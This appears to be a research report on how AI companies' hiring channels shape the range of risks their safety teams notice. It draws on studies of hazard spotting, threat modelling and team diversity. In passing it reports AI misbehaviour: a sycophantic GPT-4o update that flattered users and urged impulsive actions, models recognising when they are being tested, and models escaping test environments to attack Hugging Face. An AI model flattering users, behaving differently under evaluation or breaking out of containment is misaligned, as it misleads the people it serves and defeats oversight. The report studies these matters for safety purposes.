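# How Hiring Channels Affect the Range of Risks AI Safety Teams Notice

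## How AI safety teams are hired and what it means to notice a risk

An AI safety team consists of staff at an AI company who look for, test for and reduce dangers from the company's own models. These dangers range from a chatbot that flatters someone in a mental health crisis to a model that breaks into other people's computers or helps a user make a biological weapon. People join these teams through several hiring channels: recommendations from colleagues, work-sample tests, fellowships that serve as long trials and, occasionally, contests.

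The channel a company hires through might affect which dangers its safety team thinks of. A former fraud investigator and an academic who has trained neural networks for ten years will probably worry about different things in a new model. Each has a threat perspective, meaning the knowledge, assumptions and habits that make some dangers easy to think of and others hard. If a company keeps hiring people with the same threat perspective, the team may overlook whole classes of danger. This seems plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it by tracing hiring channels through to the risks that the resulting teams noticed. The existing studies each cover only part of that link, and many were done in workplaces very different from an AI company.

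### What the teams do

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team as the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) The team's members read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, set up realistic situations in which a model with bad aims might commit sabotage, and study what goes on inside the networks. They also contribute to the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's document on severe risks and the safeguards they require.

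Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what the most advanced models mean for national security, and Anthropic lists its subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. For 2026 the team chose to concentrate on self-improving and highly autonomous AI, according to Anthropic's job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*. In March 2026 Anthropic grouped the team with two others, one studying how people use AI and the other its effect on jobs, in a new Anthropic Institute staffed by machine-learning engineers, economists and social scientists. The institute started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. In a group that size, one hire may be the only person who knows a subject well.

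OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to track four kinds of catastrophic risk: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team. OpenAI denied this in a statement to TNW and said that research leaders for the three subjects all report to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

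AI companies change which risks they track. OpenAI no longer includes persuasion among its tracked categories. Shah and Farquhar recount that Google DeepMind added misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in the second version of its framework and harmful manipulation in the third. The two companies moved in opposite directions on persuasion and manipulation, which look like nearly the same danger. Who was on the teams may or may not help explain the difference.

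### Five stages of hiring

Hiring can narrow or widen a team at five points: who hears of the job, who applies, who passes screening, who accepts the offer and who stays. *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, the Google DeepMind team's call for applicants (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), shows the first four fairly clearly.

Farquhar and Shah posted the call for applications on the team's own newsletter and assumed that readers probably already knew how company safety teams differ from the rest of the field. That assumption is likely right, but a toxicologist or fraud investigator with no ties to AI safety was much less likely to see the call. They also describe the team's outlook, including its focus on systems far more capable than today's, and say openly that they do so mainly to select for applicants who are enthusiastic about it. Location requirements can narrow the pool further, as Anthropic requires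 everyone it hires for the Frontier Red Team's cyber role to move to San Francisco before starting.

Google DeepMind first screens applicants by CV and a short note on why they want the job. Those who pass have a brief interview, a fairly small number go on to about four longer ones, and the last few have conversations to match them with a team. Farquhar and Shah especially want people who already believe that AGI might come soon and might threaten humanity, though they add that team members disagree a good deal about the details and the best plan. They write that the team's focus on future systems has probably made it late to some useful work on present ones. They attribute this to the focus and don't mention hiring, but their call for applicants selects for people who share that focus.

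Other employers screen differently. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning, and many employees never went to college. In its advert for the red-team job, the company accepts equivalent experience in place of a bachelor's degree.

After an offer, the candidate decides whether to join. Google DeepMind's process usually takes at least a couple of months, long enough for some people to take other jobs. Farquhar and Shah link to answers for people with reservations about joining the company at all. Someone who thinks AI companies are themselves the main danger may well drop out at this stage.

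Events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 show how much can change at the last stage. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the company's launch safety reports, resigned and called its culture broken (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI also fired three safety researchers. They say the company punished them for being outspoken, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). One of the three, Mikita Balesni, was by their own account among the first people to notice that AI models had started to recognise when someone was testing them. Whoever is right about the dismissal, a company loses a perspective on threats when such a person leaves.

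In the 1980s, the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a theory that links several of these stages. He argued that people are drawn to organisations whose members seem like themselves, that members prefer to admit people like themselves, and that those who fit badly leave, so an organisation's people grow more alike over time. In *Some Differences Make a Difference*, Jackson, Brett and colleagues (1991) tested parts of this theory on the top management teams of 93 bank holding companies over four years. Teams with more varied members had higher turnover, executives who differed from their teammates were more likely to leave, and teams that recruited from inside the firm were more alike afterwards. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues later compared about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations and found that those within each organisation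 had relatively similar personalities.

The attraction stage has weaker support. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher gave people job offers from two organisations and looked at who accepted which. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. These studies are only indirect evidence about AI safety, since they covered people such as bank executives rather than red-teamers, and two managers with similar personalities might still worry about quite different dangers.

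### Referrals, work samples and contests

In a referral, someone the employer already trusts puts forward or vouches for a candidate. Referrals can matter at the first stage, when a friend mentions the job, and again at screening, when the employer gives weight to the friend's opinion. AI safety employers rely heavily on them. Hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research, which runs a training programme for the field, treated experience of working with a candidate, or a trusted colleague's endorsement, as the strongest signal. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the field's publications on hiring, concludes that personal connections may be the most promising way in for people outside research, such as operations staff.

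A work sample is a selection task that copies part of the job, such as a coding exercise or a short research project. A fellowship, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, works the same way but lasts months. In a contest, the organiser sets a problem, judges the entries and awards prizes, and may then recruit from the best entrants, as OpenAI planned to do with its Preparedness Challenge in 2023.

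Real hiring mixes these channels. A candidate for Anthropic's red-team job might hear of it from a friend and have a record in hacking competitions, which the company lists as a plus. The same person also explains in writing why they want to work there and, under the company's usual process for technical roles, codes in front of an interviewer. Saying that this person "came through a referral" names only one of several influences, which makes it hard to compare teams by channel. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Reviewers facing thousands of applications have little time for each, so some strong candidates probably also miss out for fairly random reasons.

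### Thinking of a risk, voicing it, ranking it and acting on it

In this report, noticing a risk means thinking of it. Telling others about it, ranking it as important enough to compete with other priorities, and acting on it are separate steps. A company can fail at any of the four, and an outsider can't tell which one failed because the result is always a missing safeguard.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what staff knew beforehand. They had thought of the risk and had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI ranked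 those impressions below good test scores and a trial in which users liked the new model, and it launched the update. It started building sycophancy tests into its release process only after the withdrawal.

In a second case, the failure came later in the sequence. Months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, two employees had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep releases on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report. The employees say no new safeguards followed. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously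 and has internal channels for reporting them, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. If the employees' account is right, a more varied team would have added little here, because two people had already noticed the problem and reported it.

Hiring most directly affects the first of the four steps, since people bring their threat perspectives with them. Voicing a risk depends far more on how safe it feels to speak. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI fired, say that how the company handled their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Those colleagues may notice the same risks as before, but their managers would hear less about them.

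### Why safety work depends on problem finding

Much technical work starts from a stated problem, such as making a program faster or lowering an error rate. Safety staff do this kind of work too, but somebody first has to work out what could go wrong, which is called problem finding. A test measures only what somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, but none of the tests it ran before release tracked sycophancy.

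A company can respond quickly to a danger it already tracks. Cybersecurity had been one of OpenAI's tracked risks since 2023, with a threshold for "critical" capability. When tests over a few days suggested that Astra, a model in development, might have reached that threshold, the company concluded that it could not rule this out and published the news the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It also slowed the model's development, TNW reports.

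Another way to find problems is to release a product and watch what happens. OpenAI defends a version of this approach, writing that it cannot predict every issue and that real-world use helps to reveal the subtle ones. Sycophancy is arguably an example, since it took a few days of wide use for the problem to become clear. Robinson objects, in an Atlantic essay quoted in Bot Mutiny, that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. If he is right, dangers that nobody foresaw will do more harm each year, and so will gaps in what a safety team can think of.

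### Cognitive and demographic diversity

Cognitive diversity means differences in what team members know, how they frame a problem and how they search for answers. Demographic diversity means differences in identity, such as age, sex or ethnicity. Twin sisters who grew up in the same house, one now a machine-learning researcher and the other a hospital pharmacist, would give nearly identical answers on a demographic form. But if both were shown a chatbot that gives medical advice, the researcher might ask whether someone could trick it into ignoring its instructions, while the pharmacist might ask whether it can identify common drugs that are dangerous together.

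*The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) notes that psychological attributes correlate only weakly with demographic ones, so a company cannot infer its employees' perspectives on threats from their ages and ethnicities. It also warns against ignoring demography, because people sort each other into insiders and outsiders by visible traits, which affects how they work together. The research does not cleanly separate psychological from demographic diversity. In the bank study, Jackson and colleagues counted field of study and career experience alongside age, although the first two are much closer to what a person knows.

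### The argument in four steps

The case that hiring channels affect which dangers a company examines rests on four claims:

1. People differ in the risks they notice.
2. A team whose members differ notices more risks than a team whose members are alike.
3. Hiring channels change how much the members of a team differ.
4. Who is on the team affects which risks the company examines.

Each claim could be false even if the others are true. The first would be false if people from different backgrounds mostly listed the same dangers, perhaps because they had all read the same things about AI. The second could be false because varied teams can be harder to run. Jackson and Chung find evidence that diversity raises conflict and turnover and weakens cohesion, but also that it goes with more innovation and better strategic decisions. A team whose members often misunderstand each other may notice fewer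 risks than they would have noticed separately.

The third claim fails if the channels all draw on one pool. A contest, a referral and a fellowship could each bring in a recent machine-learning graduate who follows the same few blogs. The claim would also fail over time if a channel brought in unusual people who then left, as the dissimilar bank executives tended to do. The fourth claim fails wherever release dates, laws or senior executives determine what gets examined, regardless of what the safety staff have thought of. No matter how the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring had been hired, the tests would still have gone ahead on schedule.

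## Measuring the range of risks a team notices

The claim that people differ in the risks they notice is the easiest of the four to test. A researcher can show several people the same system, ask each to write down what could go wrong, and compare the lists. Researchers have done this in defence procurement, hospitals and software design, though apparently not yet with an AI company's safety staff.

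### Coverage and added coverage

Suppose a team examines a new model before launch. Let R be the set of all real risks of some defined kind, such as every way in which the model could help someone commit fraud. Let N₁ be the risks in R that the first team member notices, N₂ those that the second notices, and so on up to Nₖ. The team's coverage is the share of R that at least one member notices:

coverage = |N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ| / |R|

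The vertical bars mean "the number of risks in", and ∪ merges the lists so that a risk on several of them counts once. A candidate's added coverage is the number of real risks that the candidate notices and nobody already on the team does:

added coverage = (risks the candidate notices) − (those the team already notices)

Here is an example with ten risks and four candidates:

| Candidate | Risks noticed | Number noticed | Added to a team of A alone |
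|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 6 | – |
| B | 1 to 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 2 to 6 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 7 to 9 | 3 | 3 |

A company that hires the three top scorers gets A, B and C, who together cover six of the ten risks. A and D alone cover nine, for one fewer salary. D has the lowest score of the four but is the only one who notices risks that A misses. If the company had hired D first, A would be the best addition, because added coverage depends on who is already there. None of the four notices risk 10, so a company that hired them all would still miss it.

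This count treats all risks as equally serious. If risks 7 to 9 were minor, D would add little value. A company can account for this by weighting each risk by its severity and adding up the weights instead.

### When two people miss the same risks

In practice people don't carry fixed lists in their heads, and someone may think of a risk on Monday that they would have missed on Friday. Suppose two people each notice a given risk with probability 0.6, so each misses it with probability 0.4. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

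P(both miss) = 0.4² + ρ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.16 + 0.24ρ

If two people each notice 60% of risks, independently of each other, both miss a given risk 16% of the time. Together they do as well as one person who notices 84% of risks, who may be very hard to find. If the correlation between what they notice is 0.5, both miss the risk 28% of the time. If they always miss the same risks, the figure is 40%, and the second person adds nothing. If each tends to notice what the other overlooks, the correlation is negative and the figure falls below 16%.

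People who have never met can still miss the same risks, because some risks are harder to notice than others. Suppose two people each notice half of the risks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, so each notices 60% on average. If the same risks are hard for both, together they miss 1% of the easy risks and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. Suppose instead that the risks that are hard for one person are easy for the other, as they might be for a machine-learning researcher and a fraud investigator. Together they then miss only 7% of the risks (0.1 × 0.7), although each still notices 60% on average.

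Software testers face the same problem when they choose which bug-finding methods to combine. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows that the result depends on how good each method is and on how far the methods depend on each other. An employer who looks only at individual scores misses the second factor.

### Estimating the risks that nobody noticed

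Biologists estimate how many animals live in a wood by catching some, marking them, letting them go and later catching a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of the population. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists of risks.

Let N be the unknown total, N₁ and N₂ the lengths of two people's lists, and N₁₂ the number of risks on both. If the second list is a fair sample of all the risks, the first person should have noticed the same share of that list as of the whole set:

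N₁₂ / N₂ = N₁ / N, and therefore N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

If one person lists 12 risks and another lists 10, with six in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together they have listed 16 different risks, so about four are on neither list.

Now suppose that all 10 of the second person's risks are also on the first person's list. The estimate becomes 12 × 10 / 10, or 12, so the first person may have noticed every risk. But two people who trained together and worry about the same dangers would produce the same result even if there were 50 risks. A like-minded team therefore tends to underestimate how much it misses, and its members may take their agreement as a sign of thoroughness.

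*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of defects. Software professionals at NASA had each searched the specifications for defects independently. One document, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, had 29 known defects. Across eight such documents, the median estimates were consistently too low. With fewer than four readers, no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best versions allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, and their median error was between 5% and 16%.

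To try this, an AI company would therefore need at least four people to write separate lists on the same subject before discussing it. A team with only one biologist would find this difficult if the subject were biology.

### Do people notice different risks?

In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome applied capture-recapture to a real safety project. The UK Ministry of Defence was paying two companies to work on competing designs for the same piece of military equipment. Each company's safety engineers listed the hazards, using the same requirements and safety standard. They spent 344 hours on the related safety tasks at one company and 350 at the other.

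Halfway through the phase, one company had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. Together they had found 56. The formula gives an estimated total of 67.5, so both had probably missed 11 or 12. Some of the gaps look surprisingly basic, as one company had not listed excessive vibration and the other had not listed inadequate ventilation. By the end, the lists were much more alike, with 40 and 41 hazards and 35 in common. The estimated total was now 46.9, and the companies had found 46.

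Caseley and colleagues suggest that the companies' work may have matured. Shared blind spots would produce the same numbers, however, so the data don't show which explanation is correct. The companies could easily have had the same blind spots, since both used the same method of analysis, along with checklists and experience of similar projects.

The comparison also depended on judgement, because one company wrote "human error" where the other listed stress, poor training and poor manuals separately. Anyone comparing lists of AI risks will face the same difficulty, since "misuse" on one list might correspond to 20 items on another.

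Usability testing gives a cleaner comparison, because everyone can watch the same recording. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse videos of test sessions and list the problems that users ran into. The evaluators found 93 problems, of which 20% appeared on all four lists and 46% on just one. Researchers call this disagreement the evaluator effect.

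Experienced professionals also miss many of the problems that their peers find. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) gave recordings to 19 experienced professionals in two groups. On average, each professional reported about a third of the problems that their group found. For problems that at least one person had called serious or critical, the average was 50% in one group and 40% in the other.

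*The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found the effect among novices and experts and for both minor and severe problems, but its size is less certain. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports that agreement between evaluators ranges from 5% to 65% in research on the effect. But MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* reports an average of 59% across nine controlled studies. Some of those studies were very small, and three of the nine figures come from a single paper with only two evaluators per product.

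These evaluators did much the same job, so some of their differences may be due to chance. One person might look away at the wrong moment, and another might get tired during the last video. Chance differences are useful to an employer because even a similar second person will catch some of what the first missed. But they don't show that a second person from another field would catch more.

A researcher could separate chance from threat perspective by asking each person to do the exercise twice and looking for differences that persist. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models find security flaws, similarly has each model search for the same 95 known flaws four times and counts how many it finds at least once. This shows how much a searcher gains just by looking again, which is the right baseline for judging what a different searcher adds.

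### How background and training affect what people miss

In *Identify the Influence of Risk Attitude, Work Experience, and Safety Training*, Eiter and Bellanca (2020) compared how many hazards people with different jobs noticed. They showed 49 people, one at a time, scenes from a limestone mine on a 360-degree screen and asked them to press a button whenever they saw a hazard. The scenes contained 101 hazards, many of them staged, so the researchers knew the full list. Safety professionals found significantly more hazards than mining students did. Experienced miners, who averaged almost 14 years in the industry, did not differ significantly from any other group. But each group had only 11 to 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

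The result suggests that practice in looking for hazards helps more than years of working near them. But Eiter and Bellanca compared how many hazards each person found, and the coverage a person adds to a team depends on which hazards they find. The miners might have found only hazards that the safety professionals also found, like B in the example above, or they might have found a few that the professionals missed, like D.

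*Developing hazard recognition skill among the next-generation of construction professionals* (Albert, Jeelani and Han, 2020) tested 45 graduate students who were about to enter the construction industry on photographs of building sites. The students recognised 38% of the hazards. After a training session that gave them a list of ten energy sources to check for (such as gravity, electricity and chemicals) and feedback on what they had missed, they recognised 58.5% on a new set of photographs. Both figures are probably too high, because the full list of hazards included only those found by the students or by 17 safety professionals, and so left out any that everyone missed.

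Albert and colleagues also asked the students why they had missed each hazard. Before the training, students said 360 times that they had stopped looking after finding several hazards. Afterwards they gave this reason 47 times. Mentions of unfamiliarity with the tools or equipment fell only from 121 to 101, but the training had not been designed to address it. If AI safety work is similar, a good checklist could get a team to search longer and more widely. It would do less for a team that doesn't know how money laundering works, which may need to hire someone who does.

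Estimates of the share of hazards that go unrecognised in real workplaces vary widely. Albert and colleagues cite research suggesting that workers miss 40% to 57% of hazards. The higher figure seems to come from a study of underground coal miners, who recognised 43% of hazards, according to Eiter and Bellanca. Eiter and Bellanca also cite three British construction projects where only 10% to 33.5% of hazards went unrecognised.

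The task closest to AI safety work is threat modelling, in which people work out how someone might attack a system, ideally before anyone has finished building it. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, studied 57 master's students in computer science who used a method called STRIDE. The name stands for six kinds of threat:

- spoofing (pretending to be someone else)
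- tampering
- repudiation (denying that one did something)
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege (gaining access that one shouldn't have)

The students worked in teams of three to five. They drew a diagram of how data moved through a digital newspaper system, then used STRIDE's checklists to look for threats to each part. Two security experts judged the results of the first ten teams. On average, a team found 21 real threats, missed 39 and reported five false ones. Average recall (the share of real threats found) was 36%, and average precision (the share of reported threats that were real) was 81%. Four later teams analysed a version of the system with some security features. Their recall was 31% and their precision was 76%.

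The students don't seem to have realised how much they had missed. Teams that spent longer on the task did not find more threats, but teams that rated the search as harder did. Teams found between 8 and 53 real threats, although the students had the same nationality, were the same age and had taken nearly the same courses. Some of that spread may be because teams chose to analyse different parts of the system.

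These studies provide fairly strong evidence that people who examine the same thing notice different problems, and that most of them miss a lot. The evidence that their backgrounds explain the differences is much weaker. Testing that would take an experiment that deliberately varies who is on a team, which none of these studies set out to do.

### The true list of AI risks is unknown

Nobody knows how many real risks an AI model poses, so nobody can calculate what share of them a safety team notices. This is a serious objection to measuring coverage, but a weaker one to measuring added coverage. If D notices three real risks that A, B and C all missed, the company can count them without knowing how many risks there are in total.

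A company can also use a partial list, such as a record of what has already gone wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared staff predictions with such a record. A group of staff from each of two English hospitals had listed everything that might go wrong in prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics. The study compared their lists with 22 incidents in the hospitals' own database from the previous three years. Thirteen were of a type the groups had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type, which neither group had listed.

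The patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet notes in its summary of another study that groups analysing the same hospital process can reach quite different conclusions about what might fail. Here, though, both groups missed the same thing, so neither comparing their lists nor using capture-recapture would have revealed it.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is a public record of failures involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Test designers can compare their test cases with the registry's categories to see which kinds of failure they have left out, and a safety team could check its own list of risks in the same way. The registry separates harm that occurred from attacks that someone has only demonstrated. It can't show how likely each failure is, because public reports don't record how often agents ran without trouble.

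Incident records contain only what has already happened and become public, but many AI safety staff work on catastrophes that have never happened. To test whether people notice these risks, a researcher could plant a problem in a model and see who finds it, much as Eiter and Bellanca used staged hazards. Software engineers have tried planting bugs, but Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted bugs are much easier to find than natural ones. A team that finds every planted problem might therefore still miss most of the real ones. The exercise would be more useful for comparing two teams, or two candidates, on the same material.

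### Longer lists and false alarms

A team could lengthen its list of risks by writing down everything its members can imagine. Someone would then have to check each item, and a real danger might get lost among the imaginary ones. Added coverage therefore counts only real risks. People who notice unusual dangers may still raise more false alarms, though.

The STRIDE study allows a small test of whether longer lists are padded with false threats, because Scandariato and colleagues give results for each of the first ten teams. The three longest lists contained 139 threats in total, of which 26 (19%) were false. The seven shorter lists contained 121, of which 23 (also 19%) were false. The team with the longest list found 53 of 55 real threats and reported 15 false ones. The team that found the fewest real threats, eight, still reported seven false ones. On these numbers, the longer lists weren't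 padded, though on average each left more false threats for someone to rule out.

An experiment with ten student teams can't settle the matter, and a checklist probably limits people's imaginations more than an open question about what an AI model might do. Professionals, though, may raise fewer false alarms than students. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) notes that studies of threat analysis by experts report very high accuracy.

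How much a false alarm matters depends on how long it takes to check. Suppose D reports 15 possible risks, of which three are real and new to the team. If each takes a day to investigate, the company spends 12 days on false alarms to learn about three real risks. That time is well spent if one of the three would have let the model help with a cyberattack, but not if all three are cosmetic.

It also matters who decides that an alarm is false. In the STRIDE study, a threat counted as correct only if it matched an item in the method's own catalogue, so a real threat missing from the catalogue would have counted as a mistake. Existing staff could make the same error with a new colleague from another field, whose most original worries would match nothing on the team's list. *HoF-Bench* avoids this error. When a model reports a flaw that isn't among the known ones, the report doesn't count as a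 false positive, because nobody has checked it.

Even people who agree that a problem exists may disagree about how much it matters. In the study by Hertzum and colleagues, when several professionals reported the same problem, one rated it critical and another rated it minor in 24% to 30% of cases. The two defence companies assessed 35 shared hazards and gave the same severity to 23. For two others, one company chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Caseley and colleagues found that most of the wide gaps had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. They could find those explanations only by comparing the two ratings, and a team can't make that comparison if it deletes a newcomer's odd-looking worry after one person calls it trivial.

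## Cognitive diversity: when a mixed team finds more problems

When people notice different risks, a mixed team can find more of them than a team of the strongest individuals, as the four candidates above illustrate. But that example was invented, and with slightly different numbers the three top scorers would have made the best team. Hiring managers need to know how often a mixed team does better, and under what conditions.

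The best-known answer comes from a computer simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004). A team of ten problem solvers picked at random from a capable pool usually did better than a team of the ten best individuals. Hong and Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". According to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019), people have cited the result in support of a diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles, and in a brief to the US Supreme Court about the armed forces.

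### The Hong and Page model

The simulation has 2,000 positions arranged in a ring. Each position stands for a possible solution to a problem, such as an engine design, and has a value between 0 and 100 that shows how good the solution is. The computer picks these values at random, so a position's value can't be predicted from those of its neighbours.

Each problem solver is a small program whose search rule is three different whole numbers from 1 to 12. Take a solver with the rule (2, 4, 7) that starts at position 100, where the value is 60. It checks two places ahead, at position 102, finds a value of 45 and stays put. It then checks four places ahead, at 104, finds 71 and moves there. Next it checks seven places ahead of its new position, at 111. After the third number it goes back to the first, and it stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value.

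There are 12 × 11 × 10, or 1,320, possible rules, because the order of the numbers matters. Hong and Page ran every solver from each of the 2,000 positions and averaged the values at which it stopped. This average is the solver's individual score. In one typical run the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so even the worst was fairly good.

A team works like a relay. One solver searches until it gets stuck, the next starts from that position, and so on. When everyone has had a turn, the first solver tries again, and the team stops only when none of its members can find an improvement. Hong and Page compared teams of the top scorers with teams picked at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials:

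| Longest step allowed | Team size | Team of top scorers | Random team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 12 | 20 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 20 | 10 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random team won each time, by between one and three points. Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment with teams of nine, and the random team won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. Even the model's harshest critics got the same result when they ran it, but they disagree with Hong and Page about what causes it and whether it is relevant to hiring.

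### Why the random team wins

The top scorers are too alike because, on any given ring, a few steps happen to lead to good positions, and the solvers that use those steps get the highest scores. Grim and colleagues list the nine best rules for each of ten rings. On one ring, all nine rules contained both 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve possible steps. When a team using these nine rules gets stuck, none of its members can try the other seven steps.

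A random team has far fewer gaps. Each solver has three of the twelve steps, so the chance that it lacks a particular one is 9/12, or 75%. The chance that all ten members lack it is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. On average, a random team of ten therefore has more than 11 of the 12 steps.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) argues that this makes the contest unfair. In its replication, nearly half of the random teams had all twelve steps. Such a team can try anything a solver in the pool could try, so it would win no matter how good the top scorers' rules were. A safety team of ten people can't come close to covering every way of thinking about what an AI model might do.

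But this objection doesn't explain the whole result. When Hong and Page allowed steps of up to 20, a random team of ten would have had only about 16 of the 20 on average, yet its lead over the top scorers grew from 2.0 points to 2.6. A team can apparently benefit from having more methods than its rival without having all of them.

### The theorem and its critics

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. Its main conditions, in plain words, are:

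- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- Every solver sometimes fails to find the best solution.
- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it.
- One solver has a higher individual score than all the others.

If these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that, for some team size, a randomly chosen team will outperform an equally large team of the top scorers from a large enough pool.

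A tiny example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes the conditions easier to follow. There are four solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 on a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives the value that each of three solvers reaches from each starting point:

| Starting value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
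| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Solver 1 has the best individual average, 75, and Solvers 2 and 3 tie at 68.75. Solver 1 gets stuck at 50, but Solver 2 can get from 50 to 75, so together they reach 100 from every starting point. Solver 3 has the same average as Solver 2 but adds nothing to Solver 1. Solvers 2 and 3 together average 81.25, so by average score Romaniega is wrong that no team can beat Solver 1 without including it.

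The mathematician Abigail Thompson made the best-known attack on the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She first points out that the theorem is false as stated. If two solutions have the same value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the whole team can remain stuck. Hong and Page needed to add the assumption that no two solutions have the same value.

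With that repair the theorem is true, but Thompson considers it trivial. Suppose there are six applicants, one for each face of a die. If we roll the die 50 times and hire whoever comes up, allowing repeats, the team will almost certainly include all six. If we instead roll it 10,000 times and pick the best 50, the strongest applicant will have come up about 1,667 times, so the team will be 50 copies of that one person. By assumption, all six applicants together can always find the best solution, and one applicant alone can't. Adding copies doesn't help, because in the model a copy gets stuck in the same place as the original.

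Page suggested in a book that employers keep the theorem in mind when they choose 200 people from thousands of applicants. Thompson replies that the theorem doesn't apply to such a choice, which seems right. It compares everybody with copies of one person, but an employer can't hire 50 copies of anyone, and the second-best applicant would normally bring something the best one lacks.

Thompson also objects to the simulation. Hong and Page credited the random team's success to its diversity, which they measured by comparing rules number by number. If they were right, a team with the highest possible diversity should do even better. Thompson built such teams and found that they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Thompson therefore argues that the random team succeeded because of its randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

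Several people defended the result. According to Grim and colleagues, Page showed in 2015 that the theorem's missing condition was easy to work around, and Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other points did little to undermine how political theorists use the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy* (2020) also lists a reply by the philosopher Daniel Singer, titled *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*.

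The argument about randomness depends on how to measure diversity. By Hong and Page's measure, the rules (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are completely different because no number is in the same place. But they contain the same three steps, so a team can get a perfect diversity score and still have large gaps in the steps it can take. The online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* describes a better test, using teams built so that their members repeated each other's steps as little as possible. These teams beat the random ones at every setting because they could take more different steps. Thompson was therefore right that the original measure doesn't predict success, but probably wrong about randomness.

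Hiring managers can easily overestimate how varied a team's thinking is if they look only at its members' disciplines. A physicist, a philosopher and an economist may ask much the same questions if all three spent the past two years on the same AI safety fellowship.

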